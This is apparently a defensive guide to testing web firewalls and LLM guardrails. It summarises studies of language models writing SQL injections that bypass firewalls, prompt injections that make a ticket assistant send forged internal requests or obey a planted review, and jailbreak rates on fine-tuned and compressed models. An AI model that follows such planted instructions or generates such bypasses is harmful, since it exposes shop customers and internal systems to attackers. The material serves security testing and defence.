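The 2026 test added attacks hidden behind large amounts of meaningless text. Many WAFs inspect only the first part of a request, typically 8 to 128 kilobytes according to Check Point. If a request is longer, the WAF can let it through or block it without inspecting the rest. Cloudflare, ModSecurity, Fortinet and all three F5 configurations let the long attacks through, while Azure, AWS and Barracuda blocked long requests whether or not they contained an attack. Only CloudGuard and Google's Cloud Armor inspected the long requests completely.

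This limit matters more for an assistant than for most web forms. Some chat applications send the whole earlier conversation with each new message, and 8 kilobytes is only about 1,300 English words. A WAF that blocks long requests could cut customers off in the middle of a complaint. If it lets them through, an attacker can push an attack past the limit by pasting a long text before it. The tester should replay long conversations with an attack near the beginning, in the middle or at the end, along with equally long harmless ones.

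### SQL injections written by language models

Old public attacks are a weak test of a WAF, because its rules may have been written for those very attacks. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, used language models to write new ones. They compared seven generators on ten firewall configurations:

- Traditional takes ready-made attacks from a simulated version of SQLMap, a standard testing tool.
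- Plain GPT-4o asks the model for attacks without any examples.
- GenSQLi gives the model templates to vary. The researchers rebuilt it from an earlier paper.
- RefleXQLi has the model plan an attack in four steps. A second model reviews the attack and can send it back, for up to three rounds.
- RADAGAS retrieves passages about known attacks from public security guides and gives them to a model. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

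The table shows the percentage of attacks that passed each WAF. ModSecurity and Coraza are open-source and use the same published rules, set here to their lowest strictness. WAF-Brain and CNN-WAF are research prototypes based on machine learning. The last column shows how many attacks ran successfully on a real MySQL database with no WAF in front of it.

| Generator | WAF-Brain | CNN-WAF | ModSecurity | Coraza | Cloudflare | AWS | Ran on MySQL |
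|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAGAS, GPT-4o | 74.56 | 61.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.50 | 0.00 | 64.20 |
| RADAGAS, DeepSeek | 92.49 | 78.39 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 10.18 | 0.42 | 60.96 |
| RADAGAS, Claude | 78.20 | 80.48 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 14.70 | 4.98 | 60.52 |
| RefleXQLi | 85.77 | 70.01 | 5.70 | 0.67 | 10.39 | 33.00 | 27.80 |
| GenSQLi | 56.98 | 57.40 | 16.26 | 14.74 | 20.58 | 16.18 | 36.96 |
| Traditional | 38.18 | 50.72 | 12.94 | 11.54 | 13.70 | 14.96 | 23.12 |
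| Plain GPT-4o | 60.28 | 51.16 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 7.28 | 0.92 | 21.44 |

No generator was best everywhere, because the firewalls have different gaps. RADAGAS writes variations on well-known attacks. Rules written for those attacks stop nearly all the variations, but the two prototypes had apparently not learned to recognise them. GenSQLi did best against the rules, partly with simple conditions that are always true and often harmless. Karakoc and Yilmaz read its 813 successful attacks on ModSecurity, classed 29.3% as such conditions and found that 11.2% were not valid SQL. RefleXQLi doesn't start from a catalogue of known attacks, which may explain its lead on AWS. A tester who used only RADAGAS with GPT-4o would conclude that AWS's WAF was perfect and Cloudflare's was poor, while a tester who used only RefleXQLi would rate Cloudflare's higher.

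The high rate on Cloudflare, 49.50%, also needs some caution. Only 23% of the attacks from RADAGAS with GPT-4o were unique, so a few patterns that Cloudflare missed could account for much of that rate, and one new rule might then remove most of it. The same method reached only 10% and 15% with the other two models.

Over the ten firewall configurations, RefleXQLi has the highest average bypass rate (20.6%), followed by GenSQLi (18.7%) and RADAGAS with GPT-4o (18.6%). The published ranking puts RADAGAS with GPT-4o first, at 22.73%, because its average counts success on MySQL as if it were an eleventh firewall. RADAGAS also had an advantage because the researchers tried 12 to 24 settings for each version and reported the best, but ran the other generators at one setting.

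An attack that passes the WAF may still fail on the database. Karakoc and Yilmaz report how many attacks passed the WAF and how many worked on the database, but not how many did both. For RefleXQLi on AWS, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 27.8%.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave RefleXQLi 11 effective attacks from the GenSQLi paper as examples. Its bypass rate rose from 5.7% to 50.2% on ModSecurity, from 33.0% to 50.7% on AWS and from 10.4% to 46.0% on Cloudflare. Because 98.4% of these attacks ran on MySQL, at least 48.5% must have both passed ModSecurity and worked. The 16.26% in the table is therefore not an upper limit for ModSecurity at this level. Coraza let through only 0.02% of the same attacks with the same version of the rules, so tests need to cover the whole product, not just its rule set.

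In *GenXSS*, Babaey and Ravindran (2025) found something similar for cross-site scripting. They gave GPT-4o examples of attacks that already got past a WAF, and kept the 220 generated attacks that worked on a deliberately vulnerable website. Of these, 174 passed ModSecurity and 219 passed AWS's WAF. The rates show how easily an attacker can turn a working bypass into many, but not what share of all such attacks would get through. After the researchers added 15 rules generated from the successful attacks, ModSecurity blocked 86% of those attacks.

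Raising ModSecurity's strictness by one level stopped all of RefleXQLi's attacks, even with the 11 examples. The SQL injection study reports no tests with legitimate traffic, so it is unknown how many more legitimate requests the stricter setting would block. In Check Point's test, ModSecurity already blocked 18.6% of legitimate requests at its default settings.

### When the model sends the harmful request

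An attacker can also reach the database without sending any SQL. The attacker writes ordinary language, the model turns it into a query or web request, and the application passes that to an internal system. The harmful request starts behind the WAF, so the WAF never inspects it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes eight familiar kinds of web attack that a model can pass on this way.

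The simplest case is an assistant that writes its own database queries. If a customer asks in plain English for a table of users, the model may write a valid query that retrieves it. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because they protect the structure of a query that a programmer wrote, and here the model writes the structure.

In a case published in 2025, a shop's chatbot looked up any order number a customer gave it without checking who had placed the order. The numbers followed a pattern, so a researcher could guess them and obtain other customers' email and delivery addresses. Each message was a normal question about an order, so a WAF would have had nothing to match, and a guardrail probably wouldn't have either. The shop needed ordinary code to check who owned each order.

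In an attack on DeepSeek's chatbot, the attacker sent an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. The chat page then displayed the answer in a way that made the browser run the script. A WAF would have received only the encoded text in the request, so a test of this attack has to include the response.

### The TicketOracle testbed

To measure one of these routes, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small web application with an assistant that answers questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool fetches whatever web address the model supplies. The machine that hosts TicketOracle also runs an administration service that accepts requests only from that machine. An outsider can't contact the service directly but can try to make the assistant send it a request, an attack called server-side request forgery.

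The researchers tried five scenarios. In four, the attacker writes to the assistant and tries to make it identify running services, reveal user records, delete something, or send a request that produces no visible answer. In the fifth, the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and the assistant reads it when another customer asks about the concert.

They also wrote a hardened version of the assistant's instructions, with a list of permitted addresses and an order to refuse all others. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials, using the models as their providers served them in April 2026.

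| Model | Find services | Reveal records | Delete | No visible answer | Planted review | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
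| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hardening stopped all four direct attacks on every model. Against the planted review, it seemed to help GPT-oss and make Llama more vulnerable, but the evidence that it harmed Llama is thin because the attack changed along with the defence. The review used against the hardened version claimed that the list of permitted addresses had changed, and it may have succeeded more often against Llama because it was more persuasive. The result does show that a model may not follow a list in its prompt. If ordinary code had enforced the list, the review could not have extended it.

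The ten trials for each cell took place in one conversation, so they are not independent. Claude's refusals became shorter as the same request was repeated, which suggests that earlier turns influenced later ones. Even ten independent trials without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. A tester should start a new conversation for each trial and vary the attack.

Test results also depend on what counts as evidence of a successful attack. For most scenarios, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted a success only if the assistant sent the request and repeated the result to the user, so an assistant that deleted a record without reporting it would count as safe. For requests with no visible answer, they checked the server's log, which is the better method for any harmful action.

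The researchers didn't put a WAF in front of TicketOracle. One might have caught some direct attacks, because the attacker's messages contained internal addresses, which a rule can match. The planted review would have passed through the WAF only once, when the attacker posted it, and the customer's later question was harmless. Putting the WAF between the assistant and the administration service might not help much either, since a deletion request, like the refund command, looks the same whoever prompted it.

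The lamp shop can copy this design with a dummy administration service and a table of invented customers. The shop logs every query and internal request, gives each attack its own marker, and counts the harmful requests that reach the dummy systems. It then repeats the test with controls in ordinary code, such as a read-only database account, a check on who owns each order, and a network rule that blocks the assistant from internal addresses.

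### Four configurations

If the shop has both a WAF and a guardrail, a tester can't tell from the normal operating logs what each contributes. The WAF comes first, so the guardrail's log leaves out attacks that it would have caught if the WAF hadn't blocked them. The tester therefore runs the same attacks and harmless messages with neither filter, with only the WAF, with only the guardrail and with both. The tester keeps the model, its instructions and both filters' thresholds the same throughout.

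The results below are invented. They assume 1,000 attacks on the assistant, 1,000 ordinary web attacks and 10,000 harmless messages.

| Configuration | Attacks on the assistant blocked | Attacks on the assistant that succeed | Web attacks blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| WAF only | 190 | 200 | 920 | 60 |
| Guardrail only | 960 | 12 | 80 | 50 |
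| Both | 970 | 10 | 925 | 105 |

The WAF blocks 190 attacks on the assistant, but the guardrail also blocks 180 of those, so adding the WAF to the guardrail stops only 10 more. The shop should still keep the WAF, because it blocks most of the web attacks and the guardrail doesn't. The two filters rarely block the same harmless messages, so running both blocks almost as many harmless messages as the sum of their separate totals.

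For single-message attacks, the tester can save time by running both filters in log-only mode. One run then records whether each filter would have blocked each attack, so the tester can calculate the blocked share for all four configurations. Conversations and adaptive attacks need a separate run for each of the four configurations, each with a new attacker, because a block changes what the attacker does next. If the model's replies vary, the tester also needs to repeat runs to count successes.

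### F5's result of 19% and 97%

A published test by SecureIQLab covers two of the four configurations. F5 (2026) reports that its web firewall scored 19% against attacks on language models when tested alone, and 97% when SecureIQLab added F5's AI Guardrails. F5 engaged SecureIQLab for a separate test of the guardrail. The 19% score is plausible because a product designed to find SQL injection and bots is unlikely to recognise a prompt injection.

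Results for the guardrail alone are missing. It blocked 78% of all attacks after the firewall had missed them, and it might also have blocked some of the 19% that the firewall stopped. If neither filter affects how the other works, the guardrail's own rate is therefore between 78% and 97%. At 78%, the firewall adds 19 points to the guardrail's protection, and at 97% it adds nothing. A company that wants to put F5's guardrail behind another vendor's WAF would need to know the guardrail's own rate.

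F5 published results for two categories of attack. The combination blocked 95% of prompt injections and 100% of attacks through improper output handling, in which an application trusts harmful text from the model. OWASP's list for language-model applications has ten categories, so the 97% score covers much less than F5's phrase "all LLM attacks" suggests. The whole test used only about 2,000 attacks and harmless items, including ordinary web attacks and bots. If 200 of them were attacks on language models, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 97% would be about 94% to 99%.

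F5's separate guardrail test can't fill the gap because it must have used different attacks or settings from the combined test. F5 reports that the guardrail alone blocked 99.3% of direct prompt injections, while the guardrail and firewall together blocked 95%, and adding a firewall shouldn't reduce the number of attacks blocked. The total score of 97.09% is a separate figure that includes the firewall's results on ordinary web attacks.

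F5 also reports "93.4% false positive avoidance" for the firewall. If that means the share of harmless requests it allowed, the firewall blocked 6.6% of them, and adding a guardrail could only increase that share. A buyer should ask SecureIQLab or F5 for the false-positive rate of the combination and for both rates with the guardrail alone.

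## Comparing tailored models with baseline models

Companies rarely use a model as its developer released it. The lamp shop might train its assistant on old support conversations, buy a guard made for one filtering task, and hire a tester to write an attack program specifically for that assistant. Each of these is a tailored model, and comparing each with a baseline model shows the effect of a different kind of tailoring.

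| Tailored model | Baseline model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The application's customised model | The same model before customisation | Has customisation made the assistant easier to attack? |
| A specialised guard | A general model instructed to judge | Which filter should the shop use? |
| An attack generator built for the target | A stock attack generator | Was the attacker in the test strong enough? |

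### How customisation changes refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a company's own examples, changes the same weights. If those examples contain only helpful answers, nothing in the training reinforces the model's refusals, and it can partly lose them. In *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) suggest this is why fine-tuned models are easier to jailbreak. They add that mixing safety examples into the training data reduces the damage but doesn't remove it.

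Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals, although the gain may not hold against an adaptive attacker. Qi and colleagues attacked models that two other projects, LSA and MAGIC, had fine-tuned to resist evolving jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time against each model.

A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, doesn't change a model's weights, but it can make the model more cautious by limiting its topics and actions, or less cautious by telling it to satisfy the customer whatever happens. The TicketOracle results for planted reviews don't isolate the effect of a hardened prompt, because the review changed along with the prompt.

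A shop can isolate the effect of its assistant's system prompt by testing the assistant with no prompt, with a basic one that sets only the role and tone, and with a hardened one that lists permitted actions and tells the model to treat reviews as data. Each version gets the same attacks and the same ordinary tasks, since a prompt may also make the assistant refuse legitimate refunds. If the tester writes new attacks to defeat the hardened prompt, the tester must also run them on the other two versions.

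### Fine-tuned and compressed models in 2024

Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells guardrails. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and attacked each model with TAP, a program in which one language model writes jailbreaks and revises them based on the target's replies. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged whether they worked.

| Starting model | Attacks that succeeded | Fine-tuned versions | Attacks that succeeded |
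|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | Hermes 3, LongWriter | 100% on both |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | Hermes 2 Pro, Hermes 2 Theta, Dolphin 2.9 | 100% on all three |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | SQLCoder | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48% | CodeLlama, SQLCoder-2 | 60%, 98% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 100% | Dolphin | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 100% | Dolphin | 100% |
| MPT-7B | 98% | Intel Neural Chat | 100% |

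The Llama 3 and 3.1 models provide the best evidence, because five of their six fine-tuned versions failed on every request. SQLCoder failed on three more requests out of 50 than its baseline, which could easily be chance. The last three rows provide almost no evidence about fine-tuning, because the starting models already failed on 98% or 100% of requests and had little or no room to get worse.

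The Llama 2 row has a faulty baseline. CodeLlama was built from the plain Llama 2 model, not the chat version, so it never had the chat version's refusals to lose. The Dolphin models are a poor basis for predicting what would happen to the shop's assistant, because their makers deliberately trained them not to refuse.

Kumar and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory.

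| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Compression to 2 bits made all three models much easier to attack. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that moderate compression might make models safer, but Llama 2 got worse at 8 bits. An 8-bit copy should behave almost like the original, so a fall from 64% to 38% suggests that something else differed between the runs. It may have been the software, because the compressed copies used a different file format, and the program that runs them may lay out the conversation differently.

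With Enkrypt AI's own guardrail switched on, the attack success rate was 0% for all 26 models. With 50 requests per model, the true rate for similar requests could still be as high as 6%. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts the guardrail blocked. Because every rate was zero, the results also can't show whether the fine-tuned models remained riskier than the originals behind the guardrail, which a company that fine-tunes its model needs to know.

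### Giving both models the same attacks

In a paired test, the tester sends each attack to both models and compares the two results. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the tester has to keep everything else the same: the system prompt, the tools, the retrieved documents, the software, the randomness setting, the limit on reply length, the number of attempts and the judge. If the shop changed its system prompt at the same time as it fine-tuned the model, the tester needs to test both models with both the old and new prompts.

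Testers should not use attacks developed against only one of the models, because that model would then look worse. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of guards, left out jailbreaks that a program had optimised against a particular model, partly because such prompts are tied to that model. A tester who wants optimised attacks can develop the same number against each model and then send every attack to both.

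An adaptive attacker can't send both models the same text, because each reply influences the next attempt. The tester instead pairs the results by goal and gives the attacker the same goals, feedback and budget for each model.

The judge shouldn't be told which model wrote a reply. An automatic judge could also make more mistakes on a fine-tuned model's replies because of their style, so each model needs its own hand-labelled sample.

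### Five hundred prompts on two models

Suppose the shop sends 500 unrelated attack prompts to its fine-tuned assistant and to the same model before fine-tuning (the numbers are invented).

| | Succeeds on the base model | Fails on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the tailored model | 40 | 60 |
| Fails on the tailored model | 25 | 375 |

The success rate is 20% on the tailored model (100 prompts) and 13% on the base model (65 prompts). The 415 prompts with the same result on both models give no information about which is weaker. If the two were equally vulnerable, each of the other 85 prompts would be as likely to succeed only on one as only on the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

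McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of prompts that succeed only on the tailored model and *c* the number that succeed only on the base model. The statistic is (60 − 25)² ÷ 85, or 14.4. If the models were equally vulnerable, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 60 to 25 would occur about twice in 10,000 tests. The difference of 7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 10.6 points.

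Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. Treating the two sets as unrelated would count some of the variation between prompts as noise and give a statistic of 8.9 from the same success rates.

Two models can have the same score while only one differs significantly from a third. Waibl and colleagues found that the guard PolyGuard-Qwen and the small general model Ministral 3B each caught 92.9% of harmful requests. The leading guard, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9%, but only PolyGuard-Qwen was significantly worse. The gap is about 22 of 1,100 requests. If a filter missed everything the leader missed and 22 more requests, all 22 disagreements would favor the leader and the statistic would be 22. If a filter missed 60 requests that the leader caught, but caught 38 that the leader missed, the gap would still be 22 requests but the statistic would be only 4.9. Waibl and colleagues made ten such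 comparisons for each task, so they required stronger evidence from each one, equivalent to a statistic of about 7.9.

McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts were ten versions of each of 50 requests, the tester would have to resample whole groups of ten, as with any other clustered result. The tester should also run the base model twice on the same prompts to see how many results change through random variation alone. If 20 prompts succeed only in the first run and 22 only in the second, random variation may explain most of the 25 prompts that seemed to work only on the base model.

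### One guardrail in front of both models

A guardrail may stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on both models and still leave the tailored model much more exposed than the baseline model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shop sends 1,000 attacks to each model, with and without the guardrail.

| Model | Success without the guardrail | Success with the guardrail | Successful attacks removed |
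|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Tailored | 30% | 9% | 70% |

A vendor could truthfully report that its guardrail blocks 70% to 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But attacks succeed three times as often on the tailored model as on the base model when there is no guardrail, and 4.5 times as often when there is one. To match the base model's 2% attack success rate with the guardrail, the tailored model would need a guardrail that blocks 93% of the attacks that work on it.

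One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changed which attacks work. If it removed the model's refusals, the tailored model may answer a harmful question asked plainly, whereas the base model answers only if the question is put inside a jailbreak prompt. A filter that looks for jailbreak prompts would then miss more of the attacks that succeed on the tailored model. The tester can check this by reading the 90 attacks that got through.

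The guardrail's 80% is based on 100 successful attacks and the 70% on 300, so the difference between the two is only just larger than chance would explain. The difference between the remaining rates is much clearer, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.3% to 3.1% for the base model and 7.4% to 10.9% for the tailored one.

The guardrail stops more attacks on the tailored model (210) than on the base model (80). A shop that needs the tailored model therefore has more reason to buy the guardrail, and also more reason to limit what the assistant can do when the guardrail fails.

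### General models against five market guards

A company that needs a filter can buy a guard trained for the task or ask a general model whether each prompt is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five guards on the market with six general models. The general models received a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The test, BELLS, contained 330 harmless prompts, 330 borderline ones, 330 openly harmful ones and more than 5,000 jailbreaks built from such prompts.

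| Filter | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Openly harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | general | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
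| LangKit (WhyLabs) | specialised | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The headings of the two detection columns are swapped in the paper's main results. The table above corrects them using the separate results for each category of harm.

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse needs the broad knowledge of a general model. They call this the "bitter lesson", an existing term for the tendency of general methods with more computing power to beat hand-made specialised ones. LLM Guard illustrates their point, since it caught four in five jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests asked directly, apparently because it had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak rather than harmful content.

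The comparison in the table is less fair than it looks. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detect jailbreaks and injections, and a company would normally pair them with a content filter. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter against misuse also has to handle the prompts a content filter would catch. That is a good reason not to rely on either product alone, but it doesn't show that either is bad at detecting jailbreaks and injections. NeMo is a weak example of specialisation because in this test it was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so when GPT-4 beat it, that was mostly a newer general model beating an older one.

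GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which may have given it a small advantage even though people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones. The researchers ranked the filters by a score that gives half its weight to avoiding false positives, so a filter that flagged nothing would get 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.65 and GPT-4 got 0.93. The researchers did not measure delay or cost.

Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify harmful prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking a model to judge a prompt before answering it could therefore stop some jailbreaks, even if the same model does both. This result is relevant to companies that think a well-trained model needs no filter.

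### BELLS-O's results in 2026

BELLS-O, the successor to BELLS, reports more favourable results for specialised guards. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 filters from 17 developers and measured detection, false positives, delay and cost. They ran each specialised guard only on the tasks it was built for. The table shows a selection. The delays and costs in the jailbreak and injection rows are averages over both tasks.

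| Task | Filter | Type | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Harmful requests | GPT-5.2 | general | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| Harmful requests | Llama Guard 4 | specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
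| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | general | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini | general | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| Jailbreaks | PIGuard | specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| Injections | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| Injections | PIGuard | specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
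| Injections | gpt-oss-120b | general | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |

On openly harmful requests, the best guards were as accurate as the best general models and typically about five times as fast. But detection by specialised guards ranged from 18.3% for ShieldGemma to 94.9% for Qwen3Guard, so a buyer has to compare individual products rather than assume that any specialised guard will perform well. BELLS-O also left out borderline requests, and Qwen3Guard's lead might not extend to them. In Young's comparison, it caught only about a third of new prompts, most of which were written as plausible professional requests.

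General models did better on jailbreaks, mainly because the specialised detectors flagged so many harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues made these prompts by wrapping harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks, and labelled them harmless. A detector built to recognise the disguise will flag such a prompt, and some companies would want it to. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of them, but this greatly overstates the share of the shop's customers it would block, because they seldom write in Base64 or nested fictional scenes. The 20.3% it flagged of the plain harmless prompts in the harmful-request test is more relevant to the shop, and still far too high.

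Specialised detectors clearly outperformed the general models at detecting injections, but the general models were at a disadvantage because they were told to judge whether a prompt was harmful, with no mention of injection. An injected request for a pizza recipe is not harmful, so a general model could follow its instruction correctly and still miss the injection. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a better instruction might narrow the gap. One set of injections has also been public since 2023 and the other since 2024, so the specialised detectors may have been trained on them.

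Most newer or larger general models flagged fewer harmless prompts, but they were not consistently better at detection. In the jailbreak test, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but also caught fewer jailbreaks (86.4% against 90.5%). Some of the drop in false positives may therefore come from flagging fewer prompts overall rather than from better judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is better evidence of progress, because it flagged far fewer harmless prompts than Sonnet 4.5 (14.4% against 25.6%) and caught slightly more jailbreaks.

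When attacks were disguised as pictures made of text characters, 17 of the 19 filters caught fewer than half of them. The other two caught at least half, but they also flagged most of the harmless pictures.

### How a weak baseline flatters the winner

A specialised guard can appear better than a general model because the tester gave the general model a poor instruction. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on 1,400 harmful and harmless requests: a short question, a longer description of a moderator's job, and that description with a list of harmful categories. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict.

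| Judge | Short question | Longer description | Description with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no harmless requests with either of the first two instructions, so all its errors were missed attacks. It detected about 92% of attacks with the short question and 82% with the longer description. A vendor whose guard caught 88% of attacks could make it look better or worse than GPT-5.2 by choosing which instruction to give GPT-5.2.

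Waibl and colleagues used the short question for every general model. This treats the models alike but, as they point out, understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do. A buyer considering one particular judge should try several instructions on tuning data, then test the best one on separate data. The specialised guard should get the same amount of tuning.

Guards' scores depend on their settings too. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. It caught 94.9% of harmful requests when Waibl and colleagues counted "controversial" as harmful, and 82.3% when they didn't. A competitor could therefore claim a lead of several points over Qwen3Guard just by counting "controversial" as safe.

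The source of the test prompts can also bias the comparison. Waibl and colleagues suspected this when Ministral 3B scored highest in their first run, at about 97%, because a related Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After other models paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. A tester who generates attacks with a language model should exclude related models from the comparison, or at least check their results on attacks from another source.

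BELLS-O also includes both gpt-oss-20b, a general model, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI trained from it to classify text against a policy. The specialised version caught 89.0% of harmful requests and the general one 61.9%. But gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on about a fifth of the prompts, which the published rate leaves out, and the two models received different instructions. The training clearly made the model a more dependable filter, but the 27-point difference doesn't reliably measure how much better it recognises harm. The larger general model, gpt-oss-120b, had no specialised training and did better than both.

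### DARWIN-Guard and its starting model

Qi and colleagues made DARWIN-Guard by training Qwen3Guard on jailbreaks that their attack program kept rewriting to defeat it. Across nine sets of harmful prompts, DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the other guards.

Results varied widely between the sets in the average. On HarmBench, Qwen3Guard already caught 98.2%, and DARWIN-Guard improved this by less than a percentage point. On S-Eval, DARWIN-Guard raised the rate from 52.0% to 90.0%, though YuFeng-XGuard caught 92.0%. DARWIN-Guard let through at least as many harmless prompts as the other guards on all eight sets that Qi and colleagues used to measure over-blocking, so a more sensitive threshold doesn't explain its lead.

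The choice of baseline might explain part of DARWIN-Guard's 10.3-point lead over Qwen3Guard, which is smaller than the 12.6-point gap between Qwen3Guard's two modes in BELLS-O. A buyer therefore needs to know how the comparison treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label.

Qi and colleagues also compared DARWIN-Guard with four other versions trained with the same budget and number of examples. This comparison is stronger evidence about the training method because fewer things differ between the versions.

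| How the guard was trained | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| On a fixed set of jailbreaks from the final attack program | 89.6% |
| Against a program with 100 unchanging strategies | 90.3% |
| Against a program with 200 unchanging strategies | 92.5% |
| Against a program that gained strategies but ignored the guard's responses | 91.7% |
| Against a program that gained strategies and learned from the guard's responses | 95.0% |

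Training the guard on new attacks as it changed worked better than training it on a fixed collection, and letting the attack program learn from the guard added 3.3 points. Harmless examples were just as important. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless prompts in the training data, the guard allowed 81.5% of a set of everyday questions about physical tasks, down from 98.8%.

Training changes a model's weights but not its size, so DARWIN-Guard should be about as fast and as cheap to run as the Qwen3Guard model it started from. Retraining takes extra time, and the company would have to repeat it to keep the guard up to date with new attacks.

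### Delay, cost and decision models

The delays reported in BELLS-O depend on how the filters were run. Waibl and colleagues measured 0.19 seconds for Qwen3Guard on a powerful data-centre processor, excluding network time. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured an added delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds in his own deployment. The general models ran on their providers' servers, so their delays include network time. When Waibl and colleagues compared only filters reached over the network, the specialised ones were about three times as fast as the general models on harmful content, rather than five times.

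Cost depends even more on how a company runs the filter. Qwen3Guard cost twice as much as gpt-oss-120b when checking prompts one at a time, because the company pays for the processor even when it is idle. Checking many prompts together reduced the cost from $0.13 to $0.004 per 1,000 prompts. This saving requires steady traffic, so a small shop that receives one message a minute can't get it.

Decision models could change this comparison. They have a general model's knowledge of language but return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, so answering takes little more computation than reading the input. TypeSafe AI opened early access to one, Jev, in September 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe reports delays of 0.07 to 0.5 seconds and charges $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, judging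 1,000 messages of 250 tokens each against a 500-token policy would cost about three cents.

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Because Red Hat offers its own guardrails, readers should check whether both were tuned equally and whether their detection rates were measured at the same false-positive rate.

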